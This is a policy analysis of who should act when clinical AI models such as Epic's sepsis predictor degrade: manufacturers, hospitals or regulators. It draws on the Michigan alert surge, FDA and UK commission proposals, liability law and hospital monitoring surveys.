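Hospitals have their own interests. Their association wants the FDA to exempt administrative tools and the clinical decision-support software that Congress removed from device law. It argues that some of these tools address short-lived problems and may be used for only about six months. That is reasonable for temporary tools, but hospitals build some decision-support software themselves. If the maker of a model should monitor it, hospitals should monitor the models they build.

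The association says over 96% of AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. It suggests letting companies submit fewer applications if they provide detailed plans for monitoring after sale, which would give manufacturers something in return for the extra work. Hospitals might benefit too, since the association says vendors often pass application fees on to them.

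Patients who replied mostly wanted more transparent monitoring. The American College of Radiology (2025), writing on behalf of more than 40,000 doctors and medical physicists, described a more active role for hospitals than the other medical groups did. When a program's performance declines, the hospital commonly notifies the vendor and may audit the program itself. If patients are at risk, it may suspend access or temporarily return to an earlier version. It should then evaluate the repaired program before fully restoring it. On this account, the manufacturer repairs the program, but the hospital can act before the manufacturer agrees there is a problem.

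### A recall costs the company that decides on it

A recall costs a manufacturer money, damages its reputation and may lead to lawsuits. The company therefore has a reason to conclude that a fault is minor, that the doctor was to blame or that it needs more data. Staff make judgements at several points in the quality system, and a small bias at each can delay action for months, even if nobody lies.

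The conflict can be put as a simple comparison. Let C be the cost of a recall, L the loss the company would suffer if people linked an injury to its product, and p the chance that they do. A company that cares only about money recalls the product when

C < p × L

If L is about as large as the harm to patients, the company will act too rarely whenever p is well below 1. p is probably low for AI software, because someone has to notice a missed diagnosis, suspect the program, and then show that the doctor would have acted differently without it.

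Some medical device makers report problems late. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues studied about 4.4 million adverse event reports that manufacturers sent to the FDA from 2019 to 2022 (*BMJ*, 2025). About 71% arrived within the 30-day limit, while about 9% came more than six months after the company learned of the event. Many of the rest lacked usable dates. The delays may reflect disorganisation rather than concealment, and few of the devices used AI. Still, the figures are a reason to doubt that a manufacturer will act promptly just because the rules require it.

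Defenders of the manufacturer can reply that every other decision-maker has a conflict of interest too. A hospital that switches off a program loses a tool it has paid for and may have to admit that it harmed patients. A regulator may be too cautious because the public blames it more readily for injuries than for the lost benefits of a product it removed. Defenders can also point out that hiding a fault is risky for the manufacturer, since the eventual recall will be larger and the lawsuits worse.

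The argument that a manufacturer's own interest will lead it to fix faults works best for faults that are bound to become public. A program that crashes will quickly embarrass its maker, so the maker has every reason to fix it. But a slow rise in missed strokes may never become public, and the company's own interest offers patients little protection against it.

### Product liability

Product liability law lets injured people claim compensation for defective products. It can bring the manufacturer's interest closer to the patient's by increasing L or p.

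In the United States, the effect of liability is uneven. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the safety of devices that had passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Most AI devices come through the 510(k) process instead, which generally does not give that protection, so their manufacturers remain exposed to such claims. But courts usually hesitate to hold a company liable just for failing to recall a product, unless the government ordered a recall or the company started one and handled it badly. A patient may have a better claim that the company failed to warn of a danger it discovered after the sale.

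The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is tougher on software and expressly treats it, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. As under the old law, claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The new directive's treatment of updates matters most for drift. Under the old directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. A model that worked in 2024 and drifted by 2026 would seem to fit that defence. The new directive removes the defence when the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of one needed to keep the product safe, as long as this was within the manufacturer's control. Ignoring drift therefore becomes riskier for the manufacturer.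 If it supplies a patch and the hospital does not install it, the manufacturer has a better defence.

The directive also makes it easier to link a fault to the product. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules should help a patient who cannot examine a model's inner workings.

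Manufacturers still have some incentive to avoid calling a fix a recall. Under the directive, a court judging whether a product was defective must take account of any recall, including a voluntary one. The preamble explains that a recall does not by itself create a presumption of defect, but a cautious lawyer might still advise a company to call its patch routine maintenance. US federal courts, by contrast, generally do not admit later safety improvements as proof that a product was defective, partly to avoid discouraging repairs.

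Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury and loss of personal property. If a sepsis alarm wasted hours of nurses' time but injured no patient, the hospital could not claim under the directive, though it might have a claim under its contract.

The directive also strengthens the case for leaving retraining to the manufacturer, because anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, can become liable as its manufacturer. A hospital that retrained a model itself might fall under this rule, but it would probably run much less risk by switching the model off.

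### Missing outcomes and local failures

The pooled figures for the stroke program showed why a manufacturer might spot a fault before any hospital does, provided somebody tells the company which patients really had blocked arteries. The American College of Radiology describes access to patient records and outcomes as uneven. It adds that risk scores can be particularly hard to check, because staff may have to follow patients over time to learn whether a prediction was right.

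The manufacturer may also not know why performance has changed. According to the college, new software or equipment, different imaging settings and changes in the patient population should all trigger a fresh evaluation. The manufacturer usually learns of such changes only if the hospital reports them.

Pooling can even hide a fault. Suppose the stroke program works normally at 99 of the 100 hospitals, but a scanner update at the other one raises its miss rate from 10% to 40%. That hospital would see about 12 misses a year instead of three, which would almost never happen by chance. The total across all the hospitals would rise only from about 300 to 309, well within the usual variation, so a manufacturer looking at the average would see no problem.

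The obvious reply is that the manufacturer should collect outcomes and examine each hospital separately. Some vendors already have agreements to use hospitals' images and final reports to improve their models. The radiology college's Assess-AI registry also compares a program's outputs with radiologists' final reports, and each site's results with national figures. The college wants the FDA to count participation towards manufacturers' surveillance duties, which would give companies a reason to support the registry.

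This would help, but a radiologist's report is not the same as the patient's outcome. If the program misses a blockage and the radiologist trusts it, the two will agree and the registry will record a success. Hospitals would still have to check a sample of cases independently or follow patients to see what happened.

Generative AI complicates the claim that the manufacturer knows its own product. A device company may build on another developer's general-purpose model without knowing what data went into it or being able to retrain it. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own, according to the law firm Katten (2026). *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that the FDA also asks in the paper about master files for these models, which let a supplier give the FDA confidential information without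 showing it to the device company. The FDA could then know things about the product that its legal manufacturer does not.

### What the FDA has done since

The FDA has not turned the comments into a new monitoring duty. For fiscal 2026, it put its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life on a list of documents to finish if resources allowed, MedTech Dive reported. The guidance had been in draft since January 2025, and AdvaMed and MDMA had asked for revisions because they thought it took a one-size-fits-all approach, according to RAPS. In October 2026 the agency moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, along with a plan to draft guidance on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final version will not bind manufacturers as a regulation would.

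The August discussion paper asked for more advice, this time on generative AI. Its topics included monitoring after sale (FDA, 2026). Like the earlier request, it was not draft guidance. It drew more than 500 comments, which RAPS's *GenAI* describes as competing advice.

The most practical step so far is the FDA's contract with ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that it would monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, says that the project will analyse more than 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards. The project is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so useful results are some way off. If it works, it could supply some of the outcome data that manufacturers lack and make it harder for them to overlook a decline in performance.

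The project would still not settle who must act on a bad result. *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, told a conference in November that health systems should decide who has that authority before they introduce a tool. The article adds that someone in the hospital needs to be responsible for overriding a device immediately, suspending it across a unit and deciding when it is safe to use again.

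## The case for the hospital or other user organisation deciding

A hospital can normally stop using a model at once, without permission from the manufacturer or a regulator and without proving that the model is at fault. Its staff also tend to see odd behaviour, and any harm to patients, before anyone else does. Much of this applies to other organisations that use AI, but the best evidence comes from hospitals, especially the University of Michigan Hospital, which switched off a sepsis model in 2020.

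### Too many alerts at Michigan

The Epic Sepsis Model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Michigan's wards received an alert when the score reached 6, and many other hospitals used 5 or 6. In the spring of 2020 Michigan's nurses reported a large rise in alerts. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* quotes Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's clinical AI committee, as saying the alert levels "felt untenable". The hospital paused the alerts in April, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

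Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later checked the nurses' impression in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. They collected the model's scores from four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, and aligned them by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. To make the hospitals comparable, they used a threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

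| Week | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The nurses were right. Total alerts rose by 43% between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, while the number of patients fell by 35%.

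The cause is much less clear. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average, and sicker patients trigger more alerts. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would raise the share of patients with alerts from 9% to 14% but leave the total at 953 a day. At least 410 of the daily alerts three weeks after the first case must therefore have had another source. They could have come from new patients who were dangerously ill, since more than a quarter of those admitted in the first wave needed intensive care or died, or from the model scoring COVID-19 as if it were bacterial sepsis.

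Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their figures cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations. Describing the case as drift, or the extra alerts as spurious, may be correct, but this evidence does not establish either.

Michigan's staff had detected a real problem and could act on it without knowing its cause. If the alerts were wrong, they were wasting nurses' time in the worst weeks of the pandemic. Even if they were right, there were more than the nurses could handle, and they triggered a routine designed for bacterial sepsis. The cause matters much more when choosing a repair. A model that has drifted needs recalibration or retraining, while an overwhelmed hospital with an accurate model needs a higher alert threshold or more nurses.

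Differences between hospitals also support a local decision. The share of patients with alerts generally rose at the larger hospitals, but results at the smaller ones were mixed. If Epic had switched the model off everywhere, some hospitals would have lost it even though nothing unusual was happening there. But Michigan's pause did not help other hospitals with the same problem. The comparison showing how common the problem was appeared in November 2021, 19 months after the pause.

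### One model, many results

The Michigan study, published in 2021, found the model weak even before the pandemic. It covered 27,697 patients and close to 40,000 hospital stays. The model's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it, was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and random guessing would give 0.5. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff had to check about eight people to find one case.

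IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a summary from the university's health policy institute, attributes much of the gap to definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by picking up signs that doctors are already treating the patient. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use and discarded scores for patients whose clinicians had already stepped in. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that its definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals and patients.

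Hospitals have good reason to test AI devices locally, because a manufacturer can publish honest figures that don't cover what the hospital needs to know. For many products, the manufacturer has not even tried to answer the most important question, which is whether patients do better. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and journals for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only three of the 1,357 had studies of outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions.

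Results also vary from hospital to hospital. Outside tests of Epic's original model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Some of that range must reflect different methods. But Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient visits. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

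### What Epic has changed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. The new version combines many small decision trees instead of using a regression formula, and it learns from a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Customers can also train it on data from their own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version of a sepsis prediction model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had trained it locally (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). It beat the old version at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version.

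The new version still performs differently from site to site. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would need an alert threshold of 14 and Emory, in Atlanta, would need 37, so a single threshold set by Epic would suit few of its customers. Performance also depends on how quickly a hospital runs blood tests, because during a patient's first hour the model gives no reliable score until a complete blood count is available. About 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan began before the model could score them. The 60% refers only to the remaining cases, so at that setting the model would warn of roughly 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Epic can do little about this, because it depends on when nurses draw blood.

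False alarms also remain common. At the 60% setting, 13% of the Michigan patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. The share was almost the same in the older study, although the old version caught only a third of cases. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

Local training weakens the argument that only the manufacturer can retrain a model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, prepared the second version of Epic's sepsis model. Epic fixed the model's design and its list of inputs. The group's staff matched those inputs to their own records, trained the model on about 250,000 past visits, and ran it silently on 198,494 more before considering whether to use it. The model's measured performance still depended on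 how sepsis was defined, with three standard definitions giving AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 for the same patients.

A manufacturer's repair also has no effect until hospitals install it. In August 2025, nearly three years after the release, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original. The work of local training may be one reason some had not switched. Leaving the decision to customers meant that many kept the weaker model for years.

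### Override, suspension and restoration

Assigning the decision to the hospital leaves open who inside it decides. Marcus Schabacker of ECRI wants that settled before a tool arrives. There are good reasons to split the powers to override, suspend and restore the tool among different people.

A nurse or doctor who thinks an output is wrong for their patient should be able to disregard it immediately, because that decision requires no statistics and a mistake affects only one patient. But the problems one nurse sees in a night are weak evidence about a model the whole hospital uses, and suspending the model takes it away from colleagues who may find it useful. At Michigan, the nurses reported the alerts and the hospital paused them.

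A committee can combine reports from several wards and check whether the number of alerts has really changed, but it may meet only once a month. A sensible arrangement would let a senior clinician on duty suspend a model for a day or two, after which the committee would decide whether to extend the suspension. European hospitals will probably need a similar arrangement when their legal duty to suspend dangerous systems begins.

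Even a quick suspension has drawbacks. Wong and colleagues wanted to run Epic's two versions silently side by side in their 2026 study, but could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital that has rearranged its nurses' work around a model needs a fallback, such as routine checks of temperature and blood pressure against a simple list, before it can responsibly switch the model off.

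Restoring a model should require more evidence than suspending it, but Michigan's decision to restore this one is hard to trace. All four health systems in that study were using Epic's original model for live alerts until they moved to the second version, which Michigan did in November 2024. Michigan must therefore have switched the original alerts back on after April 2020. It is unclear when it did so, who decided, or how much weight they gave to the hospital's finding that the model performed poorly.

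Health Data Management suggests that hospitals write down who takes each of these decisions, then test the arrangement with drills and reviews of real incidents. A drill would show whether the night staff know whom to call. The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, also divides responsibility in its November brief, which gives doctors, developers and health care organisations separate duties (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

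### Do clinicians notice a faulty model?

The case for local control assumes that clinicians notice when a model goes wrong. Clinicians at Michigan did, but they noticed the number of alerts, which is much easier to spot than a fall in accuracy. When 12% of alerts are correct, a nurse who checks 25 flagged patients finds about three with sepsis. If the model lost a third of that accuracy, she would find two. She would be unlikely to report the difference, because most of the alerts were already false.

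Clinicians may stop checking a model's output when the model is more accurate. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a standard category of cancer risk, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

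When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at all experience levels chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%. This was a laboratory task. Doctors may be more careful with real patients, but they may also be more tired and have less time.

Together, the mammography experiment and the sepsis alerts suggest that people learn to ignore a tool that is usually wrong and to trust one that is usually right, and that in both cases they may fail to notice when it gets worse. If so, a hospital cannot treat the absence of complaints as evidence that a model is working.

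Those responsible for safety are often unsure too. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% did not know. Nine per cent reported an error that reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small and may over-represent people with an interest in the subject.

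Schabacker doubts that requiring a human to review every output solves the problem. If a clinician glances at an X-ray after the AI has read it, the hospital still does not know how often such glances catch a serious error. He wants hospitals to specify what the reviewer should check and to audit whether the check works. For example, a second radiologist could read a random sample of scans without seeing the AI's output, but the hospital would have to pay for that time, which is a large part of the difficulty with local control.

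### How many hospitals check their models

The latest national figures on evaluation seem to be from 2024. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed an American Hospital Association survey of US hospitals and found that 71% used predictive AI, a category that includes machine learning and older statistical formulas. Most of those hospitals said they evaluated at least some of their models.

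| Type of evaluation | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after installation | 79% | 58% |

These figures are higher than a sceptic might expect, but they probably overstate how well hospitals check their models. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and the answers usually came from chief information officers describing their own organisations. Nobody checked what they counted as monitoring, so a hospital could answer yes whether it looked at the number of alerts once a year or continuously compared the model's output with patients' outcomes. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that the survey also asked about evaluation on data from the hospital or its health system. A small hospital in a large group could therefore answer yes because headquarters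 had tested the model on patients elsewhere, and the nine-hospital comparison suggests that such tests are a poor guide to how a model performs locally.

Most of the hospitals (74%) made more than one body responsible for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. Two-thirds had a committee or task force, and 60% named department heads. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the bank's models. But it could equally mean that everybody assumes somebody else is watching. A body accountable for evaluating a model also may not have the power to switch it off.

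The workload is growing quickly. In the 2025 round of the survey, 77% of hospitals were using generative AI, more than double the rate of a year earlier (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The most common use was drafting notes from recordings of patients' appointments. A hospital can compare a sepsis score with what later happened to the patient, but checking a drafted note requires somebody to remember the conversation or listen to the recording.

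### Small and rural hospitals

Giving every hospital the decision protects patients unequally. In the 2024 survey, larger, urban hospitals and those in a group were more likely to have predictive models and more likely to evaluate the ones they had. Among hospitals in a group, 86% used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. This gap limited the harm for a while, because the hospitals least able to check a model often did not have one.

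Generative AI may be ending the gap in AI use between small hospitals and others. Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals, which are very small and mostly remote, were about eight percentage points less likely than otherwise similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but no less likely to use generative AI.

More staff would not fully solve the problem, because a small hospital sees too few cases. During Mass General Brigham's silent test, which lasted five and a half months, its two critical access hospitals had 11,215 visits combined. Between 19 and 102 visits involved sepsis, depending on the definition used. A hospital of that size would need years to measure a change in the model's miss rate with any confidence.

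A small hospital can still track the share of patients who trigger an alert each day, which requires no outcome data and no statistician. That share rose from 9% to 21% in the 24-hospital study. A nurse manager could record it every week. In a 20-bed hospital the figure would be noisy and would not show a small number of missed cases, but it might show a sharp rise in alerts or a sudden stop. Switching a model off also requires no statistics, so a small hospital can keep the power to do that and leave others to diagnose the fault.

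Before buying a product, a hospital can follow Schabacker's advice to ask who else uses it, whether those users have comparable patients and staffing, and whether anyone independent has assessed it. He also wants suppliers to disclose whose data they used for development and testing, in something like a nutrition label. A rural hospital could then at least see whether the supplier had tested the model on patients like its own.

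### Sharing the work

Defenders of local control can reply that hospitals need not do all this alone. ECRI has run a free, confidential network for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972, and it now takes reports about AI too. AI reports can cover near misses as well as harm, and can involve tools such as chatbots and note-writing software that may fall outside device law. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and issues public or targeted warnings to hospitals, manufacturers and regulators when it identifies a danger.

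This fills part of the gap that American law leaves for faults that have not hurt anyone. But it works only if someone suspects the AI, and ECRI's survey suggests that many would not. Reports also don't include how many hospitals use a product, so ten complaints could mean that it is bad or that many hospitals use it.

ECRI's new contract with the FDA should help with that, because it involves measuring performance over time instead of waiting for complaints. Participating hospitals will form an advisory group and help design the method, and Yesil expects independent evaluation reports as well as the public dashboards. In November Schabacker did not name any of the hospitals or give the value of the contract. The hospitals that volunteer will probably already have good data and staff to spare, so the results may be a poor guide to performance at the hospitals that most need the evaluation.

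In other schemes, hospitals share evidence with each other directly. Twelve US health systems formed a consortium in August 2026 with Aidoc, a company that sells diagnostic AI, to pool evidence and lessons about governance, according to Imaging Technology News' *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium* (2026). A supplier can contribute technical knowledge that hospitals lack, but it has an interest in what the group concludes about its products. The American Medical Informatics Association, a professional society, has urged institutions to share data for combined reporting, according to the summary of its advice to the FDA in AMIA's *Washington Download* (2025). A hospital can also pay an outside body to review a model, which one of the frameworks in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* recommends alongside the hospital's own checks.

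Contracts could give hospitals more power to act than they probably do now. A hospital's freedom to stop using a model is worth less if it must keep paying for it, or if the supplier can update the model without notice. A useful contract would let the hospital suspend the product without a penalty and require the supplier to warn it before each update. It would also give the hospital access to the stored scores, so that it can do the kind of analysis Michigan did, and let it publish what it finds. Large hospital groups can bargain for such terms, but a small hospital usually has to accept the supplier's standard contract unless it buys jointly with others.

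The right to publish matters because a pause is useful information for every other customer. An American hospital that switches off a model before it has seriously hurt anyone generally has no legal duty to tell the other customers. Michigan's pause became widely known because researchers on its staff wrote papers about it. Most hospitals that give up on a model presumably never publish anything about it.

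## The case for a regulator deciding

A regulator can warn every hospital at once. It can also order a reluctant manufacturer to act, whereas a hospital cannot force one to repair a product. Unlike the manufacturer, a regulator loses no sales when a product comes off the market. The main doubts are whether regulators have the staff and data to use their powers well, and whether they would withdraw useful tools too readily.

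### What a regulator can see and do

A manufacturer that weighs the cost of a recall against the risk of lawsuits may leave a harmful fault unfixed. A regulator faces neither, so it is freer to think only about patients, though it does face other pressures. According to MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026), one aim of the UK's recent review of medical AI rules was a "globally competitive" system that attracts investment. An agency with that aim might hesitate to embarrass a promising company, but it has much less at stake than the company does.

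A regulator can also combine reports that nobody else sees together. Suppose three companies sell programs that detect blocked arteries in the brain, and a scanner maker changes how its machines process images. Each company receives two or three complaints about missed blockages, few enough to blame on chance, and as competitors they would not normally compare them. A regulator that received all eight complaints could notice that they came from hospitals with the same scanner. It would still need the reports to name the scanner and its software version.

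Manufacturers start almost all recalls themselves, so a regulator's power to order one matters mostly as a threat. A company that knows the regulator can order a recall has less to gain from refusing. An order also protects patients at small hospitals that could never have found the fault on their own.

### What would make the regulator act

American device reporting mostly begins only after an event that harmed a patient or could have. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works poorly for AI. If a model gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, nobody can call that a malfunction, because the prediction left a 20% chance of it. If the model gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated, but no report about a single patient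 would reveal that.

One proposal would have manufacturers tell the FDA whenever a model's training data or conditions of use change significantly. A change in use would include a hospital taking a triage tool tested on general patients and using it to manage the queue for intensive care. Reports would be due in any quarter with such a change. Manufacturers would also compare pairs of similar patients to check that the model treats them alike. A skin cancer program that wrongly called moles malignant more often on pale skin would fail that check.

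A quarterly report like this would give the FDA a reason to look more closely before anyone is hurt. But a manufacturer can report only the changes it knows about, as Babic and colleagues concede.

They also consider replacing event reports with labels that describe the patients on whom developers trained and tested a model. If a label listed only white men aged 35 to 49 in New York, a clinic treating young Black women in California would know that the model may not work as well for its patients. A label cannot show that performance has since fallen, so they would combine it with regular exchanges between manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. They deliberately leave the details open.

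*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, proposes much narrower monitoring. It would be voluntary and would cover only medium- and high-risk devices whose design or training data gives an objective reason to expect inconsistent outputs. If a model keeps learning, the manufacturer would repeat its original tests one, three, six and twelve months after installation, then yearly. If a model has randomness built in, as generative AI usually does, hospitals would continuously track its false positives and false negatives. Hospitals using the same device would pool their results in a registry.

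The hospitals and the manufacturer would first review any bad trend in the registry, and would tell the FDA only if the device seemed to be at fault. Coleman and Pencina want to spare the FDA many alerts about problems that the device did not cause. But the manufacturer, which has a reason to blame the hospital, would then help decide whether the FDA hears about a problem.

Their choice of target is also doubtful. They define unpredictability as giving different outputs for the same input. A locked model never does this, but it can still drift. Their criteria might catch a locked model trained on unrepresentative patients, but probably not one whose patients changed later. Repeating the original tests would also miss changes in patients or scanners, because the test scans predate them. Hospitals could add recent cases of their own, at extra expense.

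Patients who wrote to the FDA in 2025 wanted it to count harms that current rules don't cover. MedTech Dive quotes Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patient rights group, who listed extra appointments, delays in care, confusion about the AI's role and emotional distress. Dan Noyes, an AI strategist with a chronic illness, wanted patients to know when AI contributes to decisions about their care and when someone updates the model.

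These measures would have picked up the mammography program that flagged three times as many women as before. American hospitals do not have to report a needless second scan and two weeks of worry, because these do not count as a serious injury. But clinics delay and recall patients for many reasons, and patients can hardly connect a delay to a program they have never heard of. Downing's measures therefore depend partly on the disclosure that Noyes wants.

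The UK has gone furthest towards giving its regulator a larger role. The MHRA set up an independent commission on medical AI in September 2025. Of the 761 respondents to its call for evidence, 73% disagreed that the current rules are sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The respondents were not a random sample, but the margin is large.

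The commission published 44 recommendations in September 2026. A government press release, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), describes the main ones, including continuous monitoring in real use, a public search tool for safety information, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds more regular performance reports, a process for manufacturers to report declining performance, and fines for those that break the law. *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the commission also wants a way to identify which version of a model a hospital is running. Without version information, the MHRA could not tell whether ten complaints concern one faulty update or several.

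The commission's most interesting recommendation is staged authorisation, which it compares to learner drivers' L-plates. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision, and the manufacturer would have to show that the model works there before getting fuller authorisation. If early results were poor, the MHRA could presumably refuse the next stage without proving that the model was dangerous. Staged authorisation would not help with a fully authorised model that drifts five years later.

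The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, but its response sets out only initial next steps (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026). Manufacturers' legal duties have not changed yet. On the same day, the MHRA invited applications for a new phase of AI Airlock, its programme for trying out regulation on real products, and this phase will focus on monitoring products after sale (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026).

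| Proposal | What would prompt the regulator | Who supplies the data | Who interprets it | What order could follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babic and colleagues: quarterly reports | A change in training data or conditions of use | Manufacturer | FDA, presumably | None named, so only existing powers |
| Babic and colleagues: labels and regular exchanges | Left open | Manufacturer, with hospitals | Hospital staff and the FDA | None named |
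| Coleman and Pencina | A bad trend that seems to be the device's fault | Hospitals and manufacturer, voluntarily | Hospitals and manufacturer, then the FDA | No new order |
| Patients' replies to the FDA | More visits, delays or distress | Patients, probably through hospitals | Left open, with results made public | None named |
| UK commission | Poor performance in use, or a breach of the law | Manufacturer, plus incident reports from clinicians and patients | MHRA | A fine or, presumably, refusal of fuller authorisation, besides existing powers to stop supply or order a recall |

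The American reformers have thought much harder about how to collect evidence than about what the FDA should do with it. That is a serious gap, because a company can ignore a bad result if the FDA is unlikely to issue an order.

### Staff, powers and data

Coleman and Pencina report that FDA officials have acknowledged the agency lacks the people and expertise to evaluate every AI device it oversees. They also cite the FDA's statement to Congress's audit office that it can require surveillance after sale only "in specific circumstances", such as after an adverse event. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said in 2024 that the agency could not do this work alone. He compared hospitals to vegetable growers downstream from a cattle farm, who have to check their own water.

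If manufacturers filed a quarterly report on each of the 1,357 AI devices cleared by December 2025, and each report took two working days to review, the FDA would need roughly 50 reviewers. Reviewing each device separately at 100 hospitals, at the same rate, would take nearly 5,000. Given the shortage of staff, a regulator could plausibly read company summaries and investigate the worrying ones, but it could not routinely decide when each hospital's copy needs recalibration.

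Regulators can save some effort by relying on each other. The MHRA plans to make more use of decisions by the FDA and other trusted agencies, according to *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026). This should help more with approving products than with handling drift, which often has a local cause.

Hiring more reviewers would not help with products outside the regulator's remit. In the US, Coleman and Pencina point out, these include sepsis tools that a hospital builds for itself. In the UK, the MHRA does not regulate voice software that only drafts notes or letters for a clinician to check, HTN reports. Manufacturers there also place many AI products in the lowest risk class themselves, so the MHRA knows little about them. Legislators could widen the remit, but that would make the staffing problem worse.

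Regulators deserve their reputation for slowness, but much of the delay comes from writing rules. The UK commission took a year to reach its recommendations, and the FDA's guidance on managing AI devices is still a draft. An urgent order can be much quicker once the regulator knows about the danger. Discovering the danger often takes longer because, as Harvey (2026) warns in *Sharp focus*, a decline can go unnoticed for months. Hospitals can suspend a model in the meantime, so the regulator does not have to act first.

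Dependence on manufacturers' data is a harder problem. Everhart and colleagues found that many manufacturers file adverse event reports late, and none of the AI device reports that Babic and colleagues examined gave the location of the event. Even a regulator with independent judgement is limited by these delays and gaps if it relies on such reports.

In 2008 the FDA launched the Sentinel Initiative to monitor drug safety. Hospitals and insurers keep their own patient records in a common format, so researchers can run the same analysis at every site without pooling the records. Coleman and Pencina credit Sentinel with detecting bleeding risks from anticoagulants and heart failure linked to some diabetes drugs, though it has also had failures. They think AI needs monitoring more specific to each device, because results depend heavily on how each hospital uses the device. ECRI's new monitoring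 project for the FDA could be a start.

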